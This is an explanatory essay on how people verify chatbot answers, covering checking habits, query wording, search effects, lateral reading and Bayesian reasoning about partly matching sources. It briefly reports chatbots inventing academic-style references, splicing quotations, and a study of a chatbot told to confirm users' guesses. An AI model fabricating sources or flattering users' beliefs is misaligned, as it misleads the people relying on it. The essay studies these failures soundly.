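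The clearest trigger for checking was a conflict with something the person already knew. Two participants checked because they thought the chatbot had credited a claim to the wrong source. Another noticed that a summary "doesn't use the language the authors used" and went back to the paper. Two became suspicious of bold statements, especially ones without a reference. One checked a list because the chatbot had merged two of its items.

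The same feature could reassure one person and worry another. One doctoral student liked references in a proper academic format, while another distrusted them because she had seen chatbots invent such references. Three people noticed that an answer cited at most five sources but listed many more, 33 in one case. Only two of them investigated.

Prior knowledge helps prompt people to check an answer, but they often lack it when they ask a chatbot for help. One participant admitted accepting unfamiliar information if it sounded plausible, although others said they took more care on subjects they didn't know. Another participant saw the term "participatory impact" for the first time, decided it was useful and didn't look it up.

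In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer, probably because few participants knew much about the topics. Average familiarity was only about two on a seven-point scale, so a slightly higher rating probably meant that the topic sounded familiar, not that the person knew enough to spot an error. The academics who noticed mistakes often knew the paper or the field.

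People also checked more when the stakes were higher, much as the cost-benefit rule predicts. One doctoral student checked strictly when writing but was more relaxed about side tasks. Two people who wanted ideas for research proposals didn't check the sources, and one explained that "It's the idea that counts". The academics saw checking as central to rigorous research and said it mattered more there than in everyday life, so other users probably check less than academics do.

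Six of the 16 participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or another piece of work. Waiting can be sensible, because someone who ends up using one claim in five avoids four checks out of five. But an unchecked claim may influence the work in the meantime, or the person may forget that it was never checked. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people may never go back to check, but the 30-minute sessions were too short to measure how often they did.

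Six people noticed inaccuracies but accepted them. A doctoral student saw that a summary said GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that can also process images. She let it pass because, for her purpose, "it amounts to the same thing". She did check where the paper's data came from, which was central to her task.

The cost-benefit rule supports her decision to ignore an error that did her no harm. But a summary that gets one detail wrong is more likely to contain other mistakes, including some that matter, so noticing a harmless error is a reason to check the important claims more carefully.

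A successful check can lead people to stop checking. One postdoctoral researcher had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, so she looked up one of the four it gave her. She found the quotation's two parts in separate sentences of the same paragraph, concluded that it was correct, and didn't check the other three. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe this as a "state of trust" brought on by a successful check.

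She concluded more from her check than it supported. The words came from the paper, but the chatbot had joined two passages into one quotation. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence that the other three quotations were accurate. If one quotation in five were faulty, checking one at random would find nothing wrong 80% of the time.

The study had 16 participants, so it can show that these things happen but not how common they are. Its account of what people let pass is also incomplete because the observers couldn't see most decisions not to check, which participants made quickly and without comment.

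### Habit or situation

If checking AI answers is mostly a habit, some people will check whatever the question, and others will never check. If it depends mostly on the situation, the same person will check a contract but not a recipe. This matters for getting people to check more, because changing a habit may require training, whereas a situation can change with the stakes or with the time and effort a check takes.

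The strongest evidence that checking is a matter of habit is the split Yazan and colleagues found between people who always searched and people who never did. But all six questions were obscure and carried the same small payment. Someone who looks up anything they don't know would have searched all six times, and someone who never bothers with quiz questions would not have searched at all, though both could behave differently at work.

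When the researchers asked people how they had decided whether to trust the answers, 115 of the 199 described checking only under certain conditions, 33 said they always checked, and 51 didn't mention checking. But only 54 people searched the ordinary web on some questions and not others, so at least 61 of those 115 searched either on every question or on none. They may have misjudged their own behaviour, or the six questions may have been too similar for their conditions to affect whether they searched.

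Researchers can also measure habit with a questionnaire. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item scale that asks people how much they verify AI output, try to understand how AI works and reflect on its wider effects. Scores were fairly stable, with a correlation between two sittings of 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions.

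The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted behaviour. They showed 191 people 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false, and asked whether each was correct. Six statements had a link to a relevant page. The others had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. People with higher scores said they had checked more statements, but the scores accounted for only 2% of the variation in reported checking. They accounted for 6% of the variation in accuracy, which was about seven percentage points higher for each extra point on the scale.

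The link with accuracy was clearest for statements without a useful page. Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere when the chatbot gave none. They may be right, but they didn't record what people opened. They also gave no credit for "unsure", which is a reasonable answer when there is no evidence. High scorers may instead have known more or been more willing to commit to an answer, and ten participants listed their own knowledge or memory as a way of verifying. The study shows that people differ in stable ways, but those differences explain little of what they did in this task.

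It is also unclear how strongly trust affects checking. Pyae found almost no correlation (0.01) between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them before acting. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.17, so trust might reduce checking slightly. Lau and colleagues similarly found that people's scores had little to do with whether they liked AI.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yazan and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. Pyae asked one question about trust and one about checking, and respondents may have described what they think they should do rather than what they do. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people opened, which is better evidence of checking, but they measured trust too late to show whether it affected checking or checking affected it. Trust may well reduce checking, but neither study establishes by how much.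 Some people also do both, such as one of Pyae's respondents, who usually trusted the chatbot but still always checked its response.

Experiments that change the stakes give firmer evidence about the situation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Newer models correctly answered most of the questions they tried, so the error rate doesn't show how often current chatbots are wrong. The experiments measured how much people relied on the advice, which is related to checking but not the same.

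In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. The researchers reminded them of this before every question. These participants asked for AI advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for participants with no money at stake. Their accuracy was 16% rather than 11%, and they declined to answer 8% of the time rather than 2%.

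Money therefore made people more careful, but at those rates they still lost about six cents per question on average, when they could have lost nothing by always declining. People who faced the same stakes without access to AI declined 41% of the time and got 27% right. A loss larger than ten cents might have changed more, but raising the loss does little if people don't suspect the answer is wrong. In another of the experiments, participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average without AI and 76 with it when no money was at stake.

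Combining money with feedback made a larger difference. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning puzzles. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the third experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the other half rejected 20%.

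The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the feedback, because the same people received both feedback and money. But feedback could have an effect that money alone doesn't, because it shows people how often the assistant is wrong. This corrects the error rate they suspect, as well as raising the stakes. Everyday users rarely get such feedback. They usually learn that an answer was wrong only if they check it, or if the mistake causes a problem they can trace back to the chatbot.

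These studies suggest that people have different checking habits and adjust them to the stakes. The evidence isn't good enough to say whether habits or stakes matter more. Nobody has yet recorded the same people's checks across tasks with clearly different stakes, which would be the most direct way to find out.

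## How people search when they check

To check an answer, people have to word a query, choose a result, read it and decide when to stop. Searching helps them catch errors when the results deal directly with the claim. If the results cover the general subject but not the claim itself, people can become more confident in a wrong answer, and some common ways of searching make this more likely.

### Wording the query

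The traveller could search for "mandatory Schengen travel insurance", which would probably bring up pages on the rule for visa applicants because they contain the same words. If he asked whether British tourists need insurance for Spain, he would be more likely to find a page about people like him.

People often word a query to fit what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote a query to learn more. Between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned to one side, depending on the topic. The lean tended to match the person's belief, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

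In another of the studies, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and only 8% said they had deliberately worded their query to confirm what they thought. The correlation between belief and query was stronger in this study (0.34), and leaving those people out barely changed the result.

The researchers assigned queries at random to test whether the wording matters. People who searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" came away with much more favourable views than people who searched for "nuclear energy is bad". The gap was 1.39 standard deviations, the largest of six topics, while the smallest was 0.29, for crime rates. When the researchers secretly showed everyone the same results for a query about caffeine, the gap disappeared, so the results caused it, not the words people had typed. ChatGPT's answers to one-sided questions also shifted beliefs,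 by about half a standard deviation on three of four topics, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view.

The effect is probably smaller in everyday searches, because most queries were neutral. When people used their own queries about caffeine, each extra point of prior belief was associated with an extra 0.64 points of belief afterwards. When everyone used a balanced query, the figure was 0.55.

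In a small study of 130 people, searching a second time did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite query would have found roughly halved the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks. Broader results also changed people's beliefs, and people found them as useful and relevant as results for their own query.

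Leung and Urminsky studied beliefs that people already held, mostly on questions with arguments on both sides. A claim in an AI answer is usually more specific. But the answer can give people both the belief and the words they search with, so the same thing could easily happen to someone who has just read that insurance is "mandatory".

### Testing only for confirmation

Peter Wason's 1960 experiment is a much older model of this kind of search. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guessed "increasing even numbers" would typically propose 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was "increasing numbers", so 8, 10, 12 would have fitted whether or not the guess was right. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

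Psychologists call this habit positive testing. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains that it is often sensible, because people find rare things more efficiently by looking where they expect them to be. The habit misleads people when their guess is narrower than the true rule, because everything that fits the guess then also fits the rule.

The traveller makes a similar mistake if he looks up the €30,000. He would find that figure whether the insurance rule covered every visitor or only visa applicants. To find out which is true, he has to look up whether the rule applies to a visitor who needs no visa.

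Batista and Griffiths also ran a version of Wason's task in which a chatbot supplied the examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants saw an example, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be right. With the ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of those who gave a final guess found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses.

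Batista and Griffiths show mathematically how this can happen even to people who reason perfectly. Suppose people think rules A and B are equally likely. An example typical of A has an 80% chance of appearing under A and a 20% chance under B, and the reverse is true for an example typical of B. Half the people guess A and half guess B, and the chatbot gives each person an example drawn from the rule they guessed. If they take these as examples of the true rule, belief in A rises to 68% on average among those who guessed A and falls to 32% among those who guessed B. The whole group's average belief in A stays at 50%, whichever rule is true. If the examples had come from the true rule, the group's average belief in that rule would have risen to 68%.

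When people ask a chatbot or a search engine for evidence that a claim is true, it looks for material that fits the request. They may mistake what it finds for a fair sample of all the evidence.

### Choosing among the results

People choose results partly by their position on the page. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) describes an earlier study of more than a hundred college students, who overwhelmingly treated a high rank on Google as a sign of reliability. In another study, students clicked on higher results even when these were less relevant to the task.

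People also look for results that match their query. Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 people how they had chosen results when checking answers from ChatGPT. Eight preferred links that closely matched the query, six looked for authoritative sources and three went for familiar websites. A badly worded query can therefore mislead people by affecting both which pages they see and which of those look most promising.

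A search may also lead back to the material the chatbot used. In interviews for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), many users of Microsoft's Copilot said they would check its answers with the same search engines they believed it drew on. If both lead to the same page, the person still has only one source.

The strongest evidence that searching can backfire comes from studies of news articles rather than AI answers. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments run in the United States between 2019 and 2021. The researchers selected popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, and professional fact-checkers judged whether each article's central claim was true. Members of the public then judged the same articles, with or without searching online.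 The table shows the percentage-point change that searching made to the share of judgements that an article was true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| New articles, searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| New articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (not statistically clear) |
| The same articles months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
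| Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (not statistically clear) |
| New articles, with a record of the search results | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, the 5.7-point rise meant people were about a fifth more likely to believe a false article. When people judged the same new article before and after searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Searching often increased belief in true articles too, so it seems to have made people more willing to believe what they read in general.

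Low-quality results probably explain part of the harm. In the last experiment, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site in their results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles was higher among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites than among people who hadn't searched. Among those who saw only very reliable sites, belief was neither higher nor lower than among people who hadn't searched. The reliable sites may have covered the topic without addressing the false claim. The researchers didn't assign the results at random, so people who saw poor results may have differed in other ways.

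The search results depended heavily on the wording of the query. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these queries returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Queries with that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while queries that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did. Researchers call a search term a data void when there is little reliable material for it and poor sources fill the results.

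These findings have limits even for news, partly because the fact-checkers often disagreed about which articles were false. When Aslett and colleagues dropped the most disputed articles, searching still increased belief in the rest, but in two of four experiments the effect was no longer statistically clear. Searching also doesn't always make people more credulous. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and the videos' average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

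### Whether searching catches AI errors

A mistake in an AI answer may be easier to expose than a false news story. If a chatbot gives the wrong compensation for a delayed flight, there may be no websites repeating the mistake, and an official page will give the right amount. But if the chatbot took its answer from a misleading page, a search may turn up the same page.

Searching helped in the largest experiment that tested it on AI answers. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 US adults nine questions with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Three answers were true, three contained a small error and three a large one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third did their own searches. Everyone rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

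| Average accuracy rating | No search results | Three fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Small errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Large errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers. Without them, people rated true answers only 0.32 points higher than answers with small errors. The gap was 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Even then, answers with small errors scored about 3.4, above the midpoint of the scale. Many people probably still thought these answers were mostly accurate.

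The conditions were favourable for checking. About 91% of the results contained a correct answer, and people who searched for themselves started with an editable query already typed in, which removed much of the difficulty of wording a search. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong, which may also have made people more suspicious than they would be with a current chatbot. Because Nahar and colleagues measured average ratings, their results don't show how many people would have rejected each wrong answer.

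People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings overall. The increase was clearest for true answers, where average confidence was 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.91 without search results. For answers with small errors, average confidence was 3.73 compared with 3.53, a difference that could be due to chance.

Huang and Hong's much smaller study points the other way. Its 15 participants judged 30 ChatGPT answers, 28 right and two wrong, to yes-or-no questions about Alzheimer's disease. They judged each answer first from their own knowledge, then again with ten Google results beside it.

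With the search results, people spent more than twice as long on each question (82 seconds instead of 39). They accepted more of the 28 right answers, an average of 21.7 instead of 19.6, but also more of the two wrong ones, about 1.5 instead of 1.0. The increase in wrong answers accepted just missed statistical significance.

Most of this change seems to have come from people who had been unsure. Huang and Hong counted "I'm not sure" as rejecting an answer. Their averages imply 15 rejections of wrong answers in the first round, but they report only three outright judgements of "incorrect", so the other 12 must have been "not sure". In the second round there were eight rejections of any kind, so at least some of the "not sure" responses had become acceptances.

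One wrong answer was that tremor is common in Alzheimer's disease. The Google results mentioned tremor as a symptom of Parkinson's disease, but didn't make clear that it set the two diseases apart. Nobody had called the answer incorrect before seeing the results, and only three did afterwards.

The study had only 15 participants, all in their twenties and from backgrounds such as computer science, and each judged just two wrong answers, so it can't reliably show how often people catch wrong answers. Everyone also judged the answers without search results first, so some of the change may have come from seeing the answers a second time. People who clicked on more links accepted fewer wrong answers, but this finding also rests on just two wrong answers per person.

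The two studies are consistent if what matters is whether the search results address the claim. Nahar and colleagues' participants nearly always had a correct answer in front of them, while Huang and Hong's participants got results about tremor and had to work out the distinction themselves. This is the most plausible explanation, but neither team tested it by varying the quality of the results.

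### Five ways of checking a source

Google searches are only part of how people check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 academics, who used several other strategies, often together. Each strategy had its own weakness.

Many asked the chatbot for sources, which worked badly when it had none that were suitable. One postdoctoral researcher, working in a new research area, asked three times. The chatbot invented convincing academic-style references and repeated the same two only partly relevant links. Even when the references are real, asking for sources that support a claim is a positive test, and the chatbot may return the closest match it finds.

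Some people confirmed that a paper existed by looking it up on Google or Google Scholar. Visani Scozzi and colleagues say that this strategy failed when a link led to a missing or different page, or when the reference was invented. But someone who can't find an invented paper has learned something useful. A real paper is more dangerous, because finding it doesn't show that it says what the chatbot claims.

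Others judged the publisher or author. They dismissed blogs and Wikipedia, and one looked up an author's publications and affiliations in a research directory. Chatbots often left out the details needed for this, so people had to look elsewhere. Reputation can also be a crude guide. One researcher skipped a paper in *Japanese Psychological Research* because the journal seemed unlikely to be highly ranked. The same person rejected another paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review, a type of study the researcher didn't want.

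Some people looked for a claim in a long document by searching for the chatbot's wording. One searched for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed "theory" and found the passage. Others failed because they couldn't remember the exact words or the chatbot had rephrased the source. People can also find the wording without finding support for the claim that matters, as the traveller would if he searched the visa page for "€30,000".

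A few people asked a second chatbot. One doctoral student was reassured when Gemini gave some of the same points as ChatGPT. Visani Scozzi and colleagues report no case where this clearly failed, but they didn't measure whether the answers were right. Two chatbots may agree because they rely on the same page. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, consulting other AI tools was not clearly linked to catching the first chatbot's errors.

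One doctoral student asked ChatGPT for an example to help him understand a formula. He didn't trust its arithmetic, so he worked out the values in a programming tool. This was a better check than consulting another text, which might contain the same error. It tested the calculation directly, though few claims in everyday answers can be tested so easily.

### How fact-checkers search

Professional fact-checkers spend less time on an unfamiliar page and more time finding out what others say about it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs beside the page instead of reading down it. Lateral reading can also include looking for an existing fact-check of the claim (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021, *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*).

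Wineburg and McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy over adoption by same-sex couples. Its website has an official-looking logo and gives the impression of a neutral medical body.

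One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds and searched for the organisation's name. On Wikipedia he found an account of how it had started, with links to newspaper coverage and critical reports. He returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, knowing who had published it.

The researchers gave participants up to two points for an accurate, well-supported description of each site. On the College's site, every fact-checker scored 2, while historians averaged 0.7 and students 0.16. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Historians often judged both sites reliable, and most students preferred the College.

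Leaving the page was not enough. According to Stanford University (2017), even historians and students who read laterally didn't always search well. For example, they left out the quotation marks that would have made the search engine look for an exact phrase. The experiments by Aslett and colleagues also show that when unreliable sites repeat a false story, someone who leaves the page may just find more copies of it.

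Lateral reading suited the bullying task well because the main problem was who had published the article. With AI answers, the publisher is often not the problem. If the traveller looked up the publisher of the visa page, he would rightly conclude that the page was reliable, but its rule still wouldn't apply to him. Lateral reading would help him more if he looked for other sources on the claim itself, such as official advice for British visitors to Spain.

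### Deciding when to stop

There is less evidence about when people stop searching than about how they search. Wineburg and McGrew cite research in which students looked only at the first page of results and quickly gave up when it didn't contain what they wanted. One of Visani Scozzi and colleagues' participants stopped after a single successful check (see the previous section).

When people stop searching may also depend on what they assume at the start. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, respondents were divided over whether they assume AI answers are accurate unless proven otherwise, averaging 3.10 on the five-point scale. Someone who makes this assumption will accept the answer if a search turns up nothing against it. That is reasonable only if the search would probably have found any error. If the traveller had searched only for pages about Schengen visas, he could have read several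 without finding any mention of visitors who need no visa.

Someone who starts out doubtful may stop too early for a different reason, because the first matching detail they find removes their doubt. In both cases, it is better to stop after finding a passage that confirms or contradicts the claim itself. If they run out of time first, the claim is still unchecked, however many pages they have opened.

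## How much a partly matching source proves

A matching detail usually raises the odds that a claim is true, but sometimes by very little. The increase depends on how often the detail would match if the claim were false. Bayes' rule is a formula for calculating the increase.

The rule works with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A claim with an 80% chance of being true has odds of 4 to 1. New evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio:

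new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding it if the claim is false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) applies the ratio to medical tests, where it is the share of ill people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. A test that came back positive for 90% of both groups would have a ratio of 1 and be useless.

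### Related and supporting pages compared

Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's claims are right. A search finds a related page for 95% of the right claims and 85% of the wrong ones. It finds a supporting page for 70% of the right claims and, because websites make mistakes too, 5% of the wrong ones. The table applies these illustrative numbers to 1,000 claims.

| What the search finds | 800 right claims | 200 wrong claims | Chance that the claim is right |
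|---|---|---|---|
| A related page | 760 | 170 | 760 of 930, about 82% |
| A supporting page | 560 | 10 | 560 of 570, about 98% |

The likelihood ratio is about 1.12 for a related page (95 ÷ 85) and 14 for a supporting page (70 ÷ 5). Searches on right claims find related pages more often than supporting ones, but a related page proves much less because searches on most wrong claims find one too.

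Someone who mistakes a related page for a supporting one will think the chance of error is under 2% when it is still about 18%, and can stop checking too early as a result. In the earlier example, another two-minute check would catch an existing error half the time, and missing one would lose the office worker an hour. At an 18% chance of error, that check would save her about 5.5 minutes on average, but she would think it saved only half a minute.

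The starting belief also matters. If only 20% of the claims were right, a supporting page would raise belief to just 78%. In the encyclopedia's own example, an American alive at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person was at least 75 multiplies the odds by about ten, but raises the chance to only 8.2%. Similarly, an implausible claim can remain quite doubtful even when a good source supports it.

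People rarely know these percentages, but they can ask whether they would probably have found the same page if the claim were false. If so, the page proves little.

### Why a matching figure impresses people

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that, for AI-generated results in science, "evidence lives in the denominator" of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a false result looks convincing. Nearly all genuine results look convincing, so looking convincing is strong evidence only if few false results do. Similarly, nearly every true claim in an AI answer has pages on its topic, so finding such a page is strong evidence only if few false claims have one.

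The model had text from the visa page when it wrote the answer, so it would probably have given the €30,000 figure whether or not it had identified which travellers the rule covers. The traveller might instead reason that the minimum cover could have been any amount, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence and the chatbot must have the insurance rules right. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between how strong such evidence seems and how strong it is "phantom evidence", and measure it by comparing the logarithms of the two likelihood ratios. In the example above, treating a likelihood ratio of 1.12 as 14 overstates it by a factor of about 12.5.

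Some philosophers of science hold that evidence used to build a theory can't also test it, because the theory was bound to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation calls this the use-novelty criterion and notes that others reject it. The criterion is still a useful warning when a chatbot takes a figure from a page and a person then finds it there, because the chatbot and the page count as only one source. The page may be excellent evidence for the figure, as an official page is for the €30,000, but the chatbot's agreement with it adds nothing. The match would mean more if the chatbot had answered without web search, because then it could easily have got the figure wrong.

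### Claims with several parts

One question in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues was which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion India-focused fund in 2025. It came from Search Arena, a public platform where people compare answers from chatbots that can search the web. The chatbot answered BlackRock, but the right answer was "None". Many sources met some of the question's conditions, but no source met them all. They described investments made in 2025 but not by an investment firm, investments by such firms in other years, investments of different amounts, and sets of smaller investments that didn't add up to $5 billion.

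The claim that BlackRock set up this fund has at least four details that could be wrong: the firm, the focus on India, the amount and the year. If each had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all four were right would be

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81%.

Confirming one detail leaves three in doubt and raises the chance that all four are correct to 86%. Confirming two raises it to 90%, and confirming three to 95%. Philosophers discuss a similar case as the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Evidence for one statement gives some support to the combination of that statement and an unrelated one, but none to the unrelated statement by itself.

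Details are rarely equally doubtful, so it matters which one a person confirms. If three of the four details were each 99% likely to be right and the fourth 84%, the whole claim would start at about the same level as before. Confirming one of the safe details would raise it by less than one percentage point, while confirming the doubtful one would raise it to 97%. Figures and names that a model has copied from a page are often the safest details and also the easiest to find on that page.

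The multiplication also assumes that the details are independent, which they often aren't. If the chatbot has the right amount, it has probably found a page about the right fund, which makes the year more likely to be right too. One confirmed detail is then stronger evidence for the others than the arithmetic suggests. But details confirmed on separate pages can prove less than they seem to. For the India question, someone might find one page about an investment firm's India fund, another about a $5 billion investment in India and a third about a deal from 2025. Each detail would have a source, but no single fund would match all three.

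Yazan and colleagues wrote the other five questions themselves, after studying what made this one hard. For three of them, the chatbot's wrong answer fits most of the question.

| Question | Wrong answer | What fits | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country has the most forest per person? | French Guiana | It has the most forest per person | It is a territory, not a country |
| Which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror? | Asian elephants | A 2006 study found that they could | Bottlenose dolphins had done so in 2001 |
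| Which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths? | Anopheles mosquito | Mosquitoes cause the most deaths | They spread disease and don't eat people |

The right answer to the last question is the Champawat tigress, which lived in Nepal and northern India. Anyone who searched for the deadliest animal would find many accurate pages about mosquitoes, but none of them would answer the question.

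Yazan and colleagues think participants often treated one corroborating source as enough, but the browser extension recorded only which pages people opened, not what they read there.

### When agreement counts

When participants in that experiment explained how they picked an answer, they most often mentioned agreement between sources. Agreement can be very strong evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who argued in 1946 that even unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently. Each false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so they would be very unlikely to choose the same one.

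Two witnesses are independent if, for someone who already knows whether the story is true, hearing it from one does not change the chance of hearing it from the other. A website that copies another is not independent of it, because a false statement on the original makes the same false statement more likely on the copy.

If a website would make a certain claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. A reader who starts out 80% confident in the claim should be 94% confident after finding it there. Finding it on a second, independent site of the same quality raises confidence to 98.5%. If the second site always copies the first, confidence stays at 94%. If it copies three times out of four and is otherwise independent, confidence rises only to 95%.

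Lewis's argument also depends on false stories differing from one another, and on the web they often don't. The chatbot's wrong answers in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues were all common in search results. Several pages could therefore agree on one of them even if their writers had worked independently, because they had all made the same natural mistake.

Weak evidence can add up, but again only if the sources are independent. Ten related pages, each with a ratio of 1.12, would raise belief from 80% to 92% if they were independent. They rarely are, since whatever brings up one page about Schengen visas will bring up the others. Pages with a ratio of exactly 1 add nothing, however many there are. The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought that agreement among independent witnesses could justify a belief even if no single report carried any weight. Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that it can't,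 if independence is defined as above.

A source that depends on another can still add evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the principle that opinions which are not independent add nothing to one another. For example, a newspaper might repeat a company's announcements but first check them and drop some of the false ones. Unlike a site that republishes everything, the newspaper adds evidence because it is more likely to repeat a true announcement than a false one.

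### Asking a second chatbot

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on a championship that doesn't exist. Futurism reported that within 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude was not. Someone who saw the claim in Gemini and checked it with ChatGPT would have found that the two agreed, though both relied on the same false article.

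That was an extreme case, because no other page covered the subject. On ordinary topics, chatbots mostly cite different pages from one another. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) recorded the pages that ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited on one day in June. Of 528 addresses, 509 (96.4%) appeared in only one system's answers. None appeared in all four, although only ten prompts had results from every system.

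Searching Google after asking a chatbot also tends to bring up different websites. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, compared the sites that four AI systems cited with Google's top ten results for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services. Of all the sites in either list, between 4% (GPT-4o) and 15% (Perplexity) appeared in both. In a separate test, the overlap was three or four percentage points higher for most systems for questions about less well-known brands. Thousands of pages rank smartphones, so these results may not hold for a question with only one official source. Different pages may also repeat the same press release.

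Chatbots often make the same mistakes even when they read different pages. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, including many that the majority vote got wrong.

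This problem may persist as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Flawed questions may cause some of the agreement in such tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) acknowledges this possibility and describes a science question on which all four models chose the same option but the official answer was different.

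Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, agreement would raise the probability that the first one's answer is right from 80% to 98%. Now suppose the second is right 90% of the time when the first is right but only 40% of the time when the first is wrong, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Agreement then raises the probability only to 87%, while disagreement lowers it to 46%, so in this example the second chatbot is more useful for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it.

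### When a related source is informative

Finding a related source shows that its subject exists, which is useful if the chatbot might have invented it. If half of a chatbot's wrong answers named papers that didn't exist, finding the paper would raise confidence in the answer from 80% to 89% (a likelihood ratio of 2). If only 2% did, the ratio would be about 1.02 and confidence would barely change. Looking up a title is therefore more useful when the chatbot often invents sources.

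Failing to find even a related page can be more informative than finding one. If finding something counts in favour of a claim, not finding it must count against the claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its entry on confirmation. In the first example, 5% of right claims and 15% of wrong ones had no related page, so an empty search would lower belief from 80% to 57%, whereas finding a related page raised it by only two points.

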